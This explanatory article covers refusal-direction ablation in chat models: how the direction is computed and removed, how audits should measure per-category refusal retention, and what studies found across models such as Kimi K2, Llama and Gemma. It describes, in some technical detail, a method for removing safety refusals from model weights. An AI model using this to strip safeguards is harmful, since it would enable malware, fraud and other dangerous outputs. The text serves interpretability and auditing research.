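# Which Harm Categories Stay Refused After a Language Model's Refusal Direction Is Removed, and Why

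## Refusal, the refusal direction and its removal

A language model refuses when it declines a request, often with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". Developers train chat models to refuse requests for malware, fraud, harassment and other material they regard as harmful. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that removing one component of a model's internal activity eliminates most of these refusals, while the model still answers ordinary questions much as before. After the removal, some models still decline some kinds of request far more often than other kinds. An auditor who sees only the overall refusal rate cannot tell which kinds these are.

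### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not follow instructions, so it may well continue a question with another question. It also does not refuse harmful requests by default.

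Fine-tuning turns the base model into a chat model. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good responses. They then use preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Safety fine-tuning is any part of this process that teaches the model to refuse. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes the stages in this order. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the Olmo 3 data mix, the safety dataset CoCoNot supplied 10,957 of about 2.1 million supervised examples and 2,203 of about 150,000 preference pairs.

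The released versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model show the effect of each stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that the base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should decline. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 3.0% in the general-purpose chat version. Preference tuning then raised it, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. In this model, at least, nearly all of the change came in the first stage of fine-tuning.

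### The residual stream

The removal acts on the residual stream. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Every layer reads from this vector, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is, at any point, the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

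A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP then works on each position separately. If x is the residual stream at the start of a layer, the layer computes

x̃ = x + Attention(x)

x(next) = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. When the model is about to refuse, a token such as the "I" in "I cannot" has a high probability.

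Elhage and colleagues point out two consequences of this design. Information that one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The stream also has enough dimensions for layers to keep different information in different parts of the space, so a researcher can hope to remove one piece without changing the rest.

### What it means for a concept to be a direction

The usual assumption about how a model stores concepts in this space is the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives it a simple form: each concept has its own vector, and the model's hidden state is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present,

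h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A concept is then a geometric direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Researchers have since found directions in language models for sentiment, emotion and the truth of factual statements (reviewed in *Representations in Motion*, 2026).

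The hypothesis has exceptions. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites studies that found features that do not fit on a single line, and *Representations in Motion* notes that directions do not always transfer cleanly from one phrasing to another. A direction computed from one set of prompts may therefore work poorly on another set, for example when the two sets cover different harm categories.

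### Computing and removing the direction

The standard estimate of the refusal direction is the difference in means. It needs a contrast set, meaning a collection of harmful prompts and a collection of harmless ones. The researcher runs the model on both, records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token position, averages each group, and subtracts:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing r by its own length gives r̂, which has the same direction and length 1.

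Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful instructions from three existing datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They took activations from the tokens that follow the user's request in the chat format, by which point the model has processed all of it. This produced one candidate vector for each layer and token position. For each model, they kept the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal, provided that adding it caused refusal and that it otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

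Because no term in the formula refers to refusal, r captures whatever differs on average between the two groups, which could include subject matter and tone as well as harmfulness. If the harmful prompts cover several categories, r is the average of the vectors each category would give separately, weighted by the number of prompts in each, so a category with few prompts contributes little. Papers also choose different groups to contrast, so what they call the "refusal direction" can be somewhat different vectors. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same subtraction to two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse.

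Ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along r̂:

x' = x − (x·r̂)r̂

The dot product x·r̂ measures how far x extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts that component from x. Arditi and colleagues applied it at every layer and token position so that no layer could restore the component. They also proved that changing the weights so that no part of the model can write along r̂ has the same effect.

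Steering goes the other way. It adds the vector to the activations, x' = x + r, to see what behaviour results.

An example in two dimensions shows all three operations. Suppose two harmful requests give the activations (5, 2) and (3, 4), with mean (4, 3), and two harmless requests give (2, −2) and (0, 0), with mean (1, −1). Then

r = (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4)

The length of r is √(9 + 16) = 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a new harmful request at x = (5, 5). Its dot product with r̂ is 3 + 4 = 7, and ablation gives

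x' = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along r̂, since 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The harmless request at (2, −2) has a dot product with r̂ of only −0.4, so it barely moves, ending at (2.24, −1.68). Steering the same request gives (2, −2) + (3, 4) = (5, 2), the original position of one of the harmful requests.

Another request is at (8, −6). Its dot product with r̂ is 4.8 − 4.8 = 0, so ablation doesn't move it. If the model refuses requests at that point, it will still refuse them after ablation.

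### The 2024 experiments

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used the 100 harmful requests in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing attacks on chat models. They gave each response two scores, one for whether it contained a common refusal phrase and one for whether a separate classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled it safe.

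Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the requests. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. For Llama-3 8B, the share of responses containing a refusal phrase fell from 0.95 to 0.01, and the share judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. The gap between 0.01 and 0.15 suggests that the choice of judge affects the result. For example, an altered Llama-3 70B, asked to prove that the Earth is flat, corrected the premise without using any refusal phrase.

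In the opposite test, adding the vector while the models answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions made them start refusing these too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Ablation mostly left the models' other abilities intact, which makes the results stronger evidence. Scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed close to their original values, though they dropped significantly in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. Every altered model did worse, however, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Subtracting r from the activations also suppressed refusal, but with more side effects. In Llama-3 8B, the prediction error on the model's own ordinary answers rose from 0.195 to 0.213 under ablation and to 0.441 under subtraction. In the two-dimensional example, subtraction would move the harmless request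 at (0, 0) to (−3, −4), well away from all the others.

### What "mediated by a single direction" claims

Saying that a direction mediates refusal means that a harmful request causes the refusal through this component of the residual stream. Arditi and colleagues call the direction necessary because the models stop refusing harmful requests without it, and sufficient because adding it makes them refuse harmless ones. The experiments support these claims on average for the models and prompts tested, with a separate direction for each model.

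The paper uses "refusal direction" as a functional label and says that the vector may represent something like harm or danger. One of its checks makes that reading plausible. In four base models, which had no safety fine-tuning, harmful prompts also produced activations closely aligned with the direction taken from the corresponding chat model, so something like the direction was present before the models had learned to refuse.

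This may not be the only direction that works. The paper presents its result as an existence proof and says that its extraction method is probably not the best one. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found distinct directions for different types of refusal, and *Minionese* (2026) summarises work that found families of such directions.

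The effect was also much weaker in some settings. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, and with each model's default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before the conversation), the altered Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78.0% of requests, while the altered Llama-2 70B did so for 4.4%. The Llama-2 system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but giving it to two smaller Qwen models made little difference, so its wording alone does not account for the gap.

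### What an aggregate can hide

The headline result combines all 100 JailbreakBench requests, which are divided into ten categories of ten, including malware, physical harm, disinformation, privacy and expert advice. Arditi and colleagues list the categories in an appendix but don't report separate results for them. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin also note this omission in *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026). With a direction computed from cybersecurity prompts, they found that refusals across 24 models fell by an average of 22.3 percentage points for misinformation but only 8.2 for copyright.

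Suppose a benchmark has one hundred requests split equally into ten categories, and two models each refuse ten of the requests after ablation. The first model refuses one request in every category, so ablation has removed most of its refusals in each. The second refuses all ten requests about physical harm and nothing else, so ablation has left that category intact. The overall refusal rate doesn't show this difference, because it is 10% for both models. A category that ablation leaves intact can add at most 10 percentage points to the overall rate here, and a small category in a benchmark with unequal categories can add even less.

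Llama-3 8B's score of 0.01 means that one response in a hundred contained a refusal phrase, so by this phrase-matching count none of the ten categories stayed mostly refused in that model. When more refusals remain, the total does not show how they are spread across categories. The original model did not refuse every request, so the comparison has to start from what it did refuse. The total also doesn't cover requests that the benchmark leaves out. JailbreakBench has no copyright category, and the researchers also excluded copyright requests from their HarmBench evaluation.

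### Five candidate explanations

Suppose an auditor measures each category separately and finds that one is still largely refused after ablation. There are five main possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

- The direction never represented the category, because the contrast set contained few or no prompts like it, and so ablation removed something on which these refusals did not depend.
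- The model refused the category more strongly to begin with, and a reduction large enough to stop other refusals was too small to stop these.
- The category has a refusal signal of its own, separate from the shared direction, which ablation does not touch.
- The model has redundant signals for refusing the category, so that when ablation removes one of them another is enough to produce the refusal.
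- Pretraining or safety fine-tuning treated the category differently, for instance through more examples or another style of refusal, and the model learned to refuse it in a way that depends less on the direction.

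## Measuring refusal by category before and after removal

The five explanations matter only if the edited model refuses one category more than others, so an auditor has to establish that first. The auditor must choose which categories to use, how many prompts to put in each, what to compare the edited model with, how to decide whether a response is a refusal, and which number to report. A poor choice on any of these can make it look as if the model still refuses a category after ablation when it doesn't, or the reverse.

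Kimi K2, a model with about one trillion parameters from the company Moonshot AI, makes a good worked example. Hadetskyi and colleagues measured its refusals by category before and after an edit aimed at cybersecurity. One of their test sets had 360 harmful prompts:

| Category | Prompts | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 106 | 88% | 51% |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 100% | 88% |
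| Copyright | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| Harassment | 50 | 88% | 74% |
| Illegal activities | 54 | 91% | 85% |
| Misinformation | 50 | 98% | 74% |

They also tested the edited model on 306 prompts of their own. The original model refused all of them. The edited model refused 7% of the prompts about cybersecurity, 44% about privacy violations, 56% about illegal goods, 75% about violence, 88% about misinformation and 100% about explicit content.

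### Choosing the categories

The same edited model gave quite different results on the two sets. Refusal of cyber-related requests fell to 51% on one and 7% on the other. Misinformation was among the more affected categories on the first set, but on the second only one category was more resistant. A category name only loosely describes its prompts, so a result for "misinformation" may not hold for another benchmark's misinformation prompts.

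A broad category can hide a narrower one that the model still refuses. Suppose "illegal activities" has 50 prompts, ten of them about cruelty to animals. If the edited model refuses all ten but only four of the other 40, the category's remaining refusal rate is 28%, which looks like a moderate effect across the whole category. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier benchmarks for using such broad categories and replace them with 44 narrower ones. They also found that ten earlier datasets covered topics very unevenly, with less than a third as many prompts on self-harm as on fraud.

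Even when categories are narrow, a prompt can belong to more than one. Hadetskyi and colleagues note that some of their prompts contain markers of several domains.

Categories can also differ in how their prompts are worded. When Xie and colleagues rephrased their prompts with technical terms, the share of prompts answered rose by 8 to 19 percentage points in all eight models they tested. Rephrasing the prompts as questions made six of the eight refuse slightly more. If a benchmark's cybercrime prompts are full of technical terms and its harassment prompts are not, part of the difference between their refusal rates comes from wording.

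The source of the prompts can reverse a finding. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared edited versions of an older and a newer Gemma model. The newer model kept 49.3 percentage points more refusal than the older one on a bank of 200 malicious-code requests, but 6.8 points less on 772 prompts from four public benchmarks.

### Prompts per category

Like JailbreakBench, SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, which is enough for an overall rate but not for a category's rate. The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed one. If a model refuses a share p of n prompts, the 95% interval is

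[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

When the model refuses all n prompts in a category, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval for its refusal rate is n/(n + z²), or n/(n + 3.84). This is 72% for 10 prompts, 93% for 50, and 96% for 100. A model that refuses none of 10 prompts could still have a true refusal rate of up to 28% in that category.

The edit appears to have had no effect on Kimi K2's refusal of explicit content, but the category had only 16 prompts, so the lower end of the interval for its refusal rate is about 81%. The model refused 88% of the 32 misinformation prompts in the same set, with an interval of 72% to 95%, so the data do not show that explicit content is more resistant than misinformation. The real uncertainty may be larger, because the set mixes 181 harmful prompts with 125 harmless ones. If only eight of the explicit-content prompts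 were harmful, the lower end would be 68%.

When a test has many categories with few prompts in each, some categories can also appear to stay refused by chance. Suppose an edited model's true refusal rate is 20% in each of 44 categories, and each category is tested with ten prompts. The chance that a given category shows five or more refusals is about 3%, but the chance that at least one of the 44 does is about 77%. An auditor who picks out the category with the most refusals should therefore retest it on new prompts before trying to explain the result.

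The interval accounts only for chance in which prompts were chosen for the test. It assumes the prompts are independent, but ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten different requests. Asking the same prompt several times, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did in *RefusalBench*, reduces the noise in each prompt's result but does not add prompts. The edit also varies with the random seed. When Young remade ten edited models with a different seed, their refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25.2. A result from one edited model may therefore depend partly on that particular edit.

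### The baseline

Kimi K2 refused 50% of the copyright prompts before the edit and 40% afterwards, a drop of ten points. Because 40% is the lowest rate on the first test set, an auditor who looked only at the edited model would wrongly conclude that ablation had removed more refusals for copyright than for any other category.

The baseline has to come from the same model, since models differ widely in what they refuse. Xie and colleagues tested 56 models and found that, on average, they gave substantive help with only 9% to 11% of requests about harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children. Most of the models readily gave legal advice, but Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for it.

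The original and edited models also have to be tested under the same conditions. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models and found that refusal rates in the non-Anthropic models varied by 26.7 to 86.7 percentage points. If the original and edited models run under different system prompts, the comparison could easily measure the effect of the prompt instead of the ablation.

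The most direct way to correct for the baseline is retention, which Young calls conditional refusal retention: of the prompts that the original model refused, the share that the edited model still refuses. Computing it requires the result for each prompt in both models. Let a be the number of prompts that both models refuse, b the number that only the original refuses, and c the number that only the edited model refuses. Then

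retention = a / (a + b)

after/before ratio = (a + c) / (a + b)

The ratio needs only the two published percentages, so it is often the only estimate available. It equals retention when there are no new refusals (c = 0) and overestimates it otherwise. New refusals do happen. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that copyright refusals increased in some of their models after the edit.

For Kimi K2, the published percentages limit how far off the ratio can be. The original model refused all 50 chemical and biological prompts, so the edited model could not add new refusals, and retention is exactly 44/50, or 88%. For misinformation, the original refused 49 of 50 prompts and the edited model refused 37, which puts retention between 73% and 76%. Retention for copyright is much less certain. The original refused 25 of 50 prompts and the edited model refused 20, so retention could be anywhere from zero,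 if all 20 refusals were new, to 80%, if all 20 were among the original 25. Zero is very unlikely, but the percentages alone cannot rule it out.

### What counts as a refusal

Many responses are neither a plain refusal nor a full answer. A model may change the subject, offer a safe alternative, give general background without the key details, or answer fully after a warning. If one category draws more of these responses than another, the labelling rule can determine which category appears to stay refused after removal.

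Xie and colleagues count a response as fulfilment if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning. They count everything else as refusal, including nonsense and responses that only repeat the question. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study of whether models behave differently when tested in Indian languages, also counts safe alternatives as refusals but has a third label for unusable output. Ablation can damage a model, and without the third label, a category in which the edited model produces gibberish would look like one it still refuses.

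A refusal rate, like any yes-or-no measure, counts a partial answer the same as a complete one. Weidener and colleagues graded responses to biology prompts on a scale of compliance and found that nine of 18 leading models often hedged but still helped with the riskiest prompts. A response that isn't a refusal also isn't necessarily harmful. In Young's main set of edited models, the HarmBench classifier, which labels harmful compliance, judged 75.1% of the responses that were not refusals to be harmful.

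### How well judges agree with people

The judge that applies the rule may be a list of phrases such as "I cannot", a classifier trained for the purpose, or a general language model with instructions. Studies usually compare judges with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Young quotes human-agreement figures that come from Xie and colleagues, who labelled 7,040 responses by hand and tested judges on 4,400 of them:

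| Judge | Agreement with people (κ) |
|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard 2 (safety classifier) | 0.39 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.53 |
| WildGuard (safety and refusal classifier) | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0.79 |
| Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned as judges | about 0.81 |

The fine-tuned judges had an advantage because they were trained on other labels by the same people. But one of them did equally well on new material. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), which measures biosecurity risks, tested it on 200 responses from 32 models and found a κ of 0.80, compared with 0.81 between two human annotators. A keyword list reached 0.54. The list was right about 93% of the responses it marked as refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones.

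In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) included edited models when they checked automated refusal judges against human labels. Two people labelled the responses of 20 original and edited models to the same ten prompts and agreed on 195 of 200. ChatGPT-5's correlation with the human labels was about 0.98, GLM-4's was 0.79 and a keyword list's was 0.75, while the open model GPT-oss had a negative correlation. The correlations are based on the number of refusals per model, so a judge can score well while mislabelling individual responses, and ten prompts are far too few to check any one category. Agnihotri and colleagues report two typical mistakes: the keyword list counted answers with standard disclaimers as refusals, and small language models missed refusals that were indirect or mixed with partial help.

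Judge errors can be concentrated in a few prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, native speakers checked 320 labels in each Indian language. Agreement was 0.85 or higher in every language except Telugu, where it was 0.56 and four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. If a harm category had only ten prompts, four like these would make its measured refusal rate unreliable.

The effect of judge error on a refusal rate is easy to calculate. Let θ be the true rate, sensitivity the share of real refusals that the judge catches, and specificity the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the rate that the judge will report:

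reported rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The keyword list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* had a sensitivity of 56.4% and a specificity of 96.2%. For a category with a true refusal rate of 80%, it would report 0.8 × 0.564 + 0.2 × 0.038, or about 46%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out the standard correction, which runs the formula backwards:

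θ = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This turns the 46% back into 80%, but only if the error rates are right for the responses being measured, and ablation can change those rates. Suppose the original and edited models both refuse all 50 prompts in a category. The original uses stock phrases, and the keyword list catches every refusal. The edited model refuses indirectly, and the list catches 56%. The reported rate falls from 100% to 56% although the edited model has not answered a single request. The reported rate can also be too high, if the edited model answers everything but adds disclaimers that are counted as refusals.

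There is good evidence that judges agree less with each other on edited models. Young compared a keyword list with WildGuard on the same responses and found that their agreement (κ) fell from 0.73 for the original models to 0.39 for 42 edited ones. Label imbalance, which tends to lower κ, cannot explain the fall because refusals and other responses were more evenly balanced after editing. Over full responses, the list counted 39.9% as refusals and WildGuard counted 31.5%. Applying the list to only the first 100 tokens made the average rates nearly match, but the two judges' rates still differed by 7 percentage points in a typical model. Young did not have people check the labels, so the comparison does not show which judge is right.

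Fiedler shows that correcting one model's results using a judge's errors on another can be misleading. In a test with biology questions, the judge was much less accurate on one model's answers than on the other's, and the shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The same problem could affect a comparison between the original and edited versions of a model, so an auditor should measure the judge's errors on each separately. With 50 prompts in a category, the two versions produce only 100 responses, so it is practical for people to label all of them for any category the edited model still seems to refuse.

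### Refusing and being unable

A model may fail to answer because it refuses or because it can't do what the user asks. While it refuses, its output doesn't show whether it has the ability. In *Willing but Unable* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model refused every code-generation request in two test sets, so it produced no valid code. Once it stopped refusing, 95% of its outputs on one set and 96.7% on the other were valid.

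After ablation, a judge can miscount a lack of knowledge as refusal. Suppose a user asks for a page of a novel that the model never memorised. The edited model may reply that it doesn't have the text, offer a summary or invent a page. If the judge counts every response without the requested content as a refusal, copyright refusals will seem to have survived ablation even though no safety behaviour was involved. The same could happen with a dangerous subject if the developer had filtered it out of the pretraining data.

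Joad and colleagues included requests that models could not fulfil for reasons unrelated to safety, such as ones that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacked or assumed the model had a body. After they ablated a direction computed from safety refusals, the models still declined about 30% to 50% of these requests, while safety refusals nearly disappeared. A harm category that contains a few such requests will therefore keep some refusals even if the model stops refusing the others.

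Labeling "I won't" and "I can't" responses separately helps distinguish refusal from inability, though a model's stated reason may be false. Testing the model on a harmless request that needs the same skill is a better check. RefusalBench groups its prompts in threes, applying the same protein-design task to a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous target. If an edited model completes the harmless version but declines the dangerous one, lack of skill probably isn't the reason, though the model could still lack knowledge of the particular target.

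### Choosing the summary number

The last choice is how to combine the refusal rates before and after removal into one number. The table below ranks the Kimi K2 categories by the after/before ratio, using counts that match the published percentages. It gives Wilson intervals for the ratio, calculated on the assumption that the edited model refused no prompts that the original model answered.

| Category | Refusals before → after | Drop (points) | After/before ratio | 95% interval |
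|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activities | 49 → 46 | 6 | 94% | 83–98% |
| Chemical and biological | 50 → 44 | 12 | 88% | 76–94% |
| Harassment | 44 → 37 | 14 | 84% | 71–92% |
| Copyright | 25 → 20 | 10 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Misinformation | 49 → 37 | 24 | 76% | 62–85% |
| Cybercrime | 93 → 54 | 37 | 58% | 48–68% |

Copyright is the only category whose rank changes much depending on the measure. It is the second most resistant by percentage-point drop, after illegal activities, but fourth by the ratio, because its ten-point drop is a fifth of its original refusal rate. It ranks last by remaining refusal rate.

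The remaining refusal rate shows how the edited model behaves, which matters to someone deciding whether it is safe to use. The percentage-point drop shows how much behaviour changed, but a category with a low baseline has less room to fall. Retention measures how well the original refusals held up, so it is the best starting point for explaining why some survive. It is less reliable when a low baseline leaves few refusals to measure it on, as with copyright, which had only 25. Other corrections for the baseline exist, but they do not always agree. When Young compared newer and older models, switching from percentage points to log-odds reversed the direction of the difference in 3 of 21 cases.

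Most of the differences in the ranking are also within the margin of error, but cybercrime has a clearly lower ratio than illegal activities, chemical and biological requests, and harassment. The interval for copyright overlaps with every other category's, so copyright could rank almost anywhere. All of these figures come from checking responses against a list of 31 refusal phrases, which Hadetskyi and colleagues acknowledge may miss subtler refusals and mislabel borderline responses. Three mislabelled responses could account for the entire drop in refusals of requests about illegal activities.

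## Which refusals remain

The Kimi K2 results cover one model, but Hadetskyi and colleagues ran the same test on 23 others. Several other studies have measured which refusals remain after ablation in smaller models. Across these studies, the remaining refusals differ modestly between harm categories and much more between models. Refusals unrelated to harm, such as declining a request that makes no sense, usually survive ablation better than refusals of harmful requests.

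### Harm categories in 24 models

The 24 models come from ten developers and range from 0.6 billion to about one trillion parameters. Hadetskyi and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from cybersecurity prompts and removed it from the weights of 30% of the layers. They then measured refusals on the same 360 prompts they used for Kimi K2, again by matching refusal phrases. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell in each category.

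| Category | Prompts | Mean drop | Median drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 50 | 22.3 | 17.0 |
| Cybercrime | 106 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| Harassment | 50 | 14.0 | 10.0 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Illegal activities | 54 | 12.3 | 6.5 |
| Copyright | 50 | 8.2 | 5.0 |

All the means are higher than the medians because some models lost far more refusals than the rest. In a typical model, the refusal rate for chemical and biological requests fell by only 8 points.

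Misinformation has the largest mean drop, almost 7 points more than the next category's. The four categories in the middle of the table are too close to rank because their means lie within 3.2 points of each other. Each prompt in a category of 50 counts for 2 points, so replacing two prompts could change the order.

Copyright refusals fell the least on average, but a low starting rate may explain this, as it partly did in Kimi K2. A rough correction is to assume that every model started from Kimi K2's refusal rates. The mean drops would then be 23% of the original refusals for misinformation, 18% for cybercrime, 16% for both copyright and harassment, and 13% to 14% for the other two categories, so copyright would no longer be the most resistant. The other models started from different rates, so the calculation only shows how much the ranking depends on the baseline.

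Kimi K2 differs from the average pattern. Its refusals fell further for cybercrime than for misinformation, and less for illegal activities than for copyright, although Hadetskyi and colleagues write that misinformation was always the most affected category and copyright the least. Copyright results varied more between models than those of any other category.

The authors work for Cracken AI, a security company that wanted a model to help with authorised hacking while still refusing other harmful requests, and they chose their contrast set for that purpose. In early experiments with more general prompts, ablation removed refusals in every category. The table therefore shows which refusals remain after removing a direction computed from cybersecurity prompts, and another contrast set could produce a different ranking. Misinformation refusals fell further than cybercrime refusals, even though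 the contrast set was about cybersecurity.

### Differences between models

The mean drop in refusal ranges from 8.2 to 22.3 points across the six categories, a spread of 14 points. Across individual models, the spread is more than 40 points. Refusal did not fall in Mistral-Large, but it fell by 22.8 points in Kimi K2, 38.9 in Qwen3-8B and about 48 in the smallest Gemma 3 model. This comparison exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because the model figures are the largest drop recorded for each model and the category figures are averages. But the gap is wide enough that knowing which model was edited probably helps predict the remaining refusals more than knowing the category does.

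Neither size nor family predicts the result well. Qwen3-14B lost only 1.4 points, although it belongs to the same family as Qwen3-8B and is less than twice its size. A small drop can also mean that the model refused little before ablation, as Hadetskyi and colleagues note of the smallest Qwen3 model. It also doesn't show that refusals would survive other forms of ablation. Hadetskyi and colleagues say that other methods remove refusals from Mistral-Large, but across all categories at once.

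Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a similar unevenness with a direction computed from general harmful requests. The refusal rates on a separate set of harmful requests were:

| Model | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.0% | 47.5% |

Llama kept about half of its refusals, and the other two models kept none. The results are not split by category, so they do not show whether Llama's remaining refusals were concentrated in a few kinds of request.

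Hadetskyi and colleagues place the same Llama-3.1-8B among the models most affected by their edit, and Arditi and colleagues found almost no refusal phrases in Llama-3 8B after ablation, so it would be premature to conclude that Llama models resist ablation. Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights of one layer, whereas Arditi and colleagues applied ablation throughout the model, which may explain part of the difference.

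A second experiment on OLMo shows how much the form of ablation matters. Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the activations at one layer instead of editing the weights. On 100 harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. The model answered 17 requests that it had previously refused and refused 33 that it had previously answered. All of these responses were coherent. Retention was therefore 73% (45 of 62), although the after/before ratio was 126%. An auditor who saw only the two overall rates would not know that the ablation had removed more than a quarter of the original refusals.

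Two studies report conflicting results for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open reasoning model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablation reduced its refusal rate on 487 prompts from 93.4% to 7.0% with one version of the direction and to 3.5% with another. Reblitz-Richardson found that one direction turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers and another turned none. A third stopped 88% of refusals by making the output incoherent, which Reblitz-Richardson did not count as success.

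How the studies treat incoherent text probably doesn't explain their disagreement. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* counts a response as a refusal when it scores below 0.4 on StrongREJECT, a measure of how useful a response is to someone with a harmful aim. Incoherent text should score low and so count as refusal, which would raise the measured rate of remaining refusals. The studies used different prompts and chose the direction in different ways, and neither gives results by category. It is still unclear whether GPT-OSS-20B keeps most of its refusals after ablation.

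### Refusals that are not about harm

Joad and colleagues compared a wider range of refusals in three models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. They divided prompts from four datasets into 11 groups. Seven concern safety or content policy. The other four contain requests that a model should not simply carry out for reasons unrelated to harm:

- incomplete requests, which leave out something the model needs
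- indeterminate requests, which have no answer the model could know
- unsupported requests, such as transcribing audio with a text-only model
- humanizing requests, which assume that the model has a body or a personal life.

Each model had one safety direction ablated and was then tested on 47 prompts from each group. WildGuard classified the responses. The table shows the share of prompts each model still refused.

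| Group | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanizing | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Indeterminate | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Unsupported | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Safety (CoCoNot) | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Safety (XSTest) | 4% | 30% | 6% |
| Safety (WildGuardMix) | 11% | 15% | 2% |
| Crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0% | 4% | 0% |
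| Unqualified advice | 6% | 4% | 2% |

Joad and colleagues give refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for the non-safety groups. That range fits Gemma, but the other two models refused only 11% and 15% of the incomplete requests, and Qwen refused 28% of the indeterminate requests and 28% of the unsupported ones.

Llama also still refused 43% of CoCoNot's 47 safety prompts, a higher rate than in three of the four non-safety groups. The 95% Wilson interval is 30% to 57%, so the true rate is very unlikely to be small. Removing the same direction eliminated nearly all of Llama's refusals of hate speech and inappropriate topics, so both CoCoNot's safety prompts and Llama's refusals of them deserve a closer look.

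The four groups at the bottom of the table come from SORRY-Bench and are the closest match to the harm categories in the 24-model study. After a general safety direction was removed, no model refused more than 11% of their prompts. The groups' order also varied by model, with Llama refusing more of the crime prompts than the hate-speech prompts and Qwen doing the opposite.

Only the Gemma column measures retention, because Joad and colleagues chose prompts that Gemma had refused before ablation and, as they acknowledge, used the same ones for Llama and Qwen. Llama may never have refused some of these prompts, in which case it kept a larger share of its own refusals than the table suggests. For example, if it had originally refused only 10 of the 47 incomplete requests, the five it still refused would be a retention of 50%, not 11%. A low figure for Llama or Qwen is therefore weak evidence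 that ablation worked, though a high figure does show that the model still refused many prompts afterwards.

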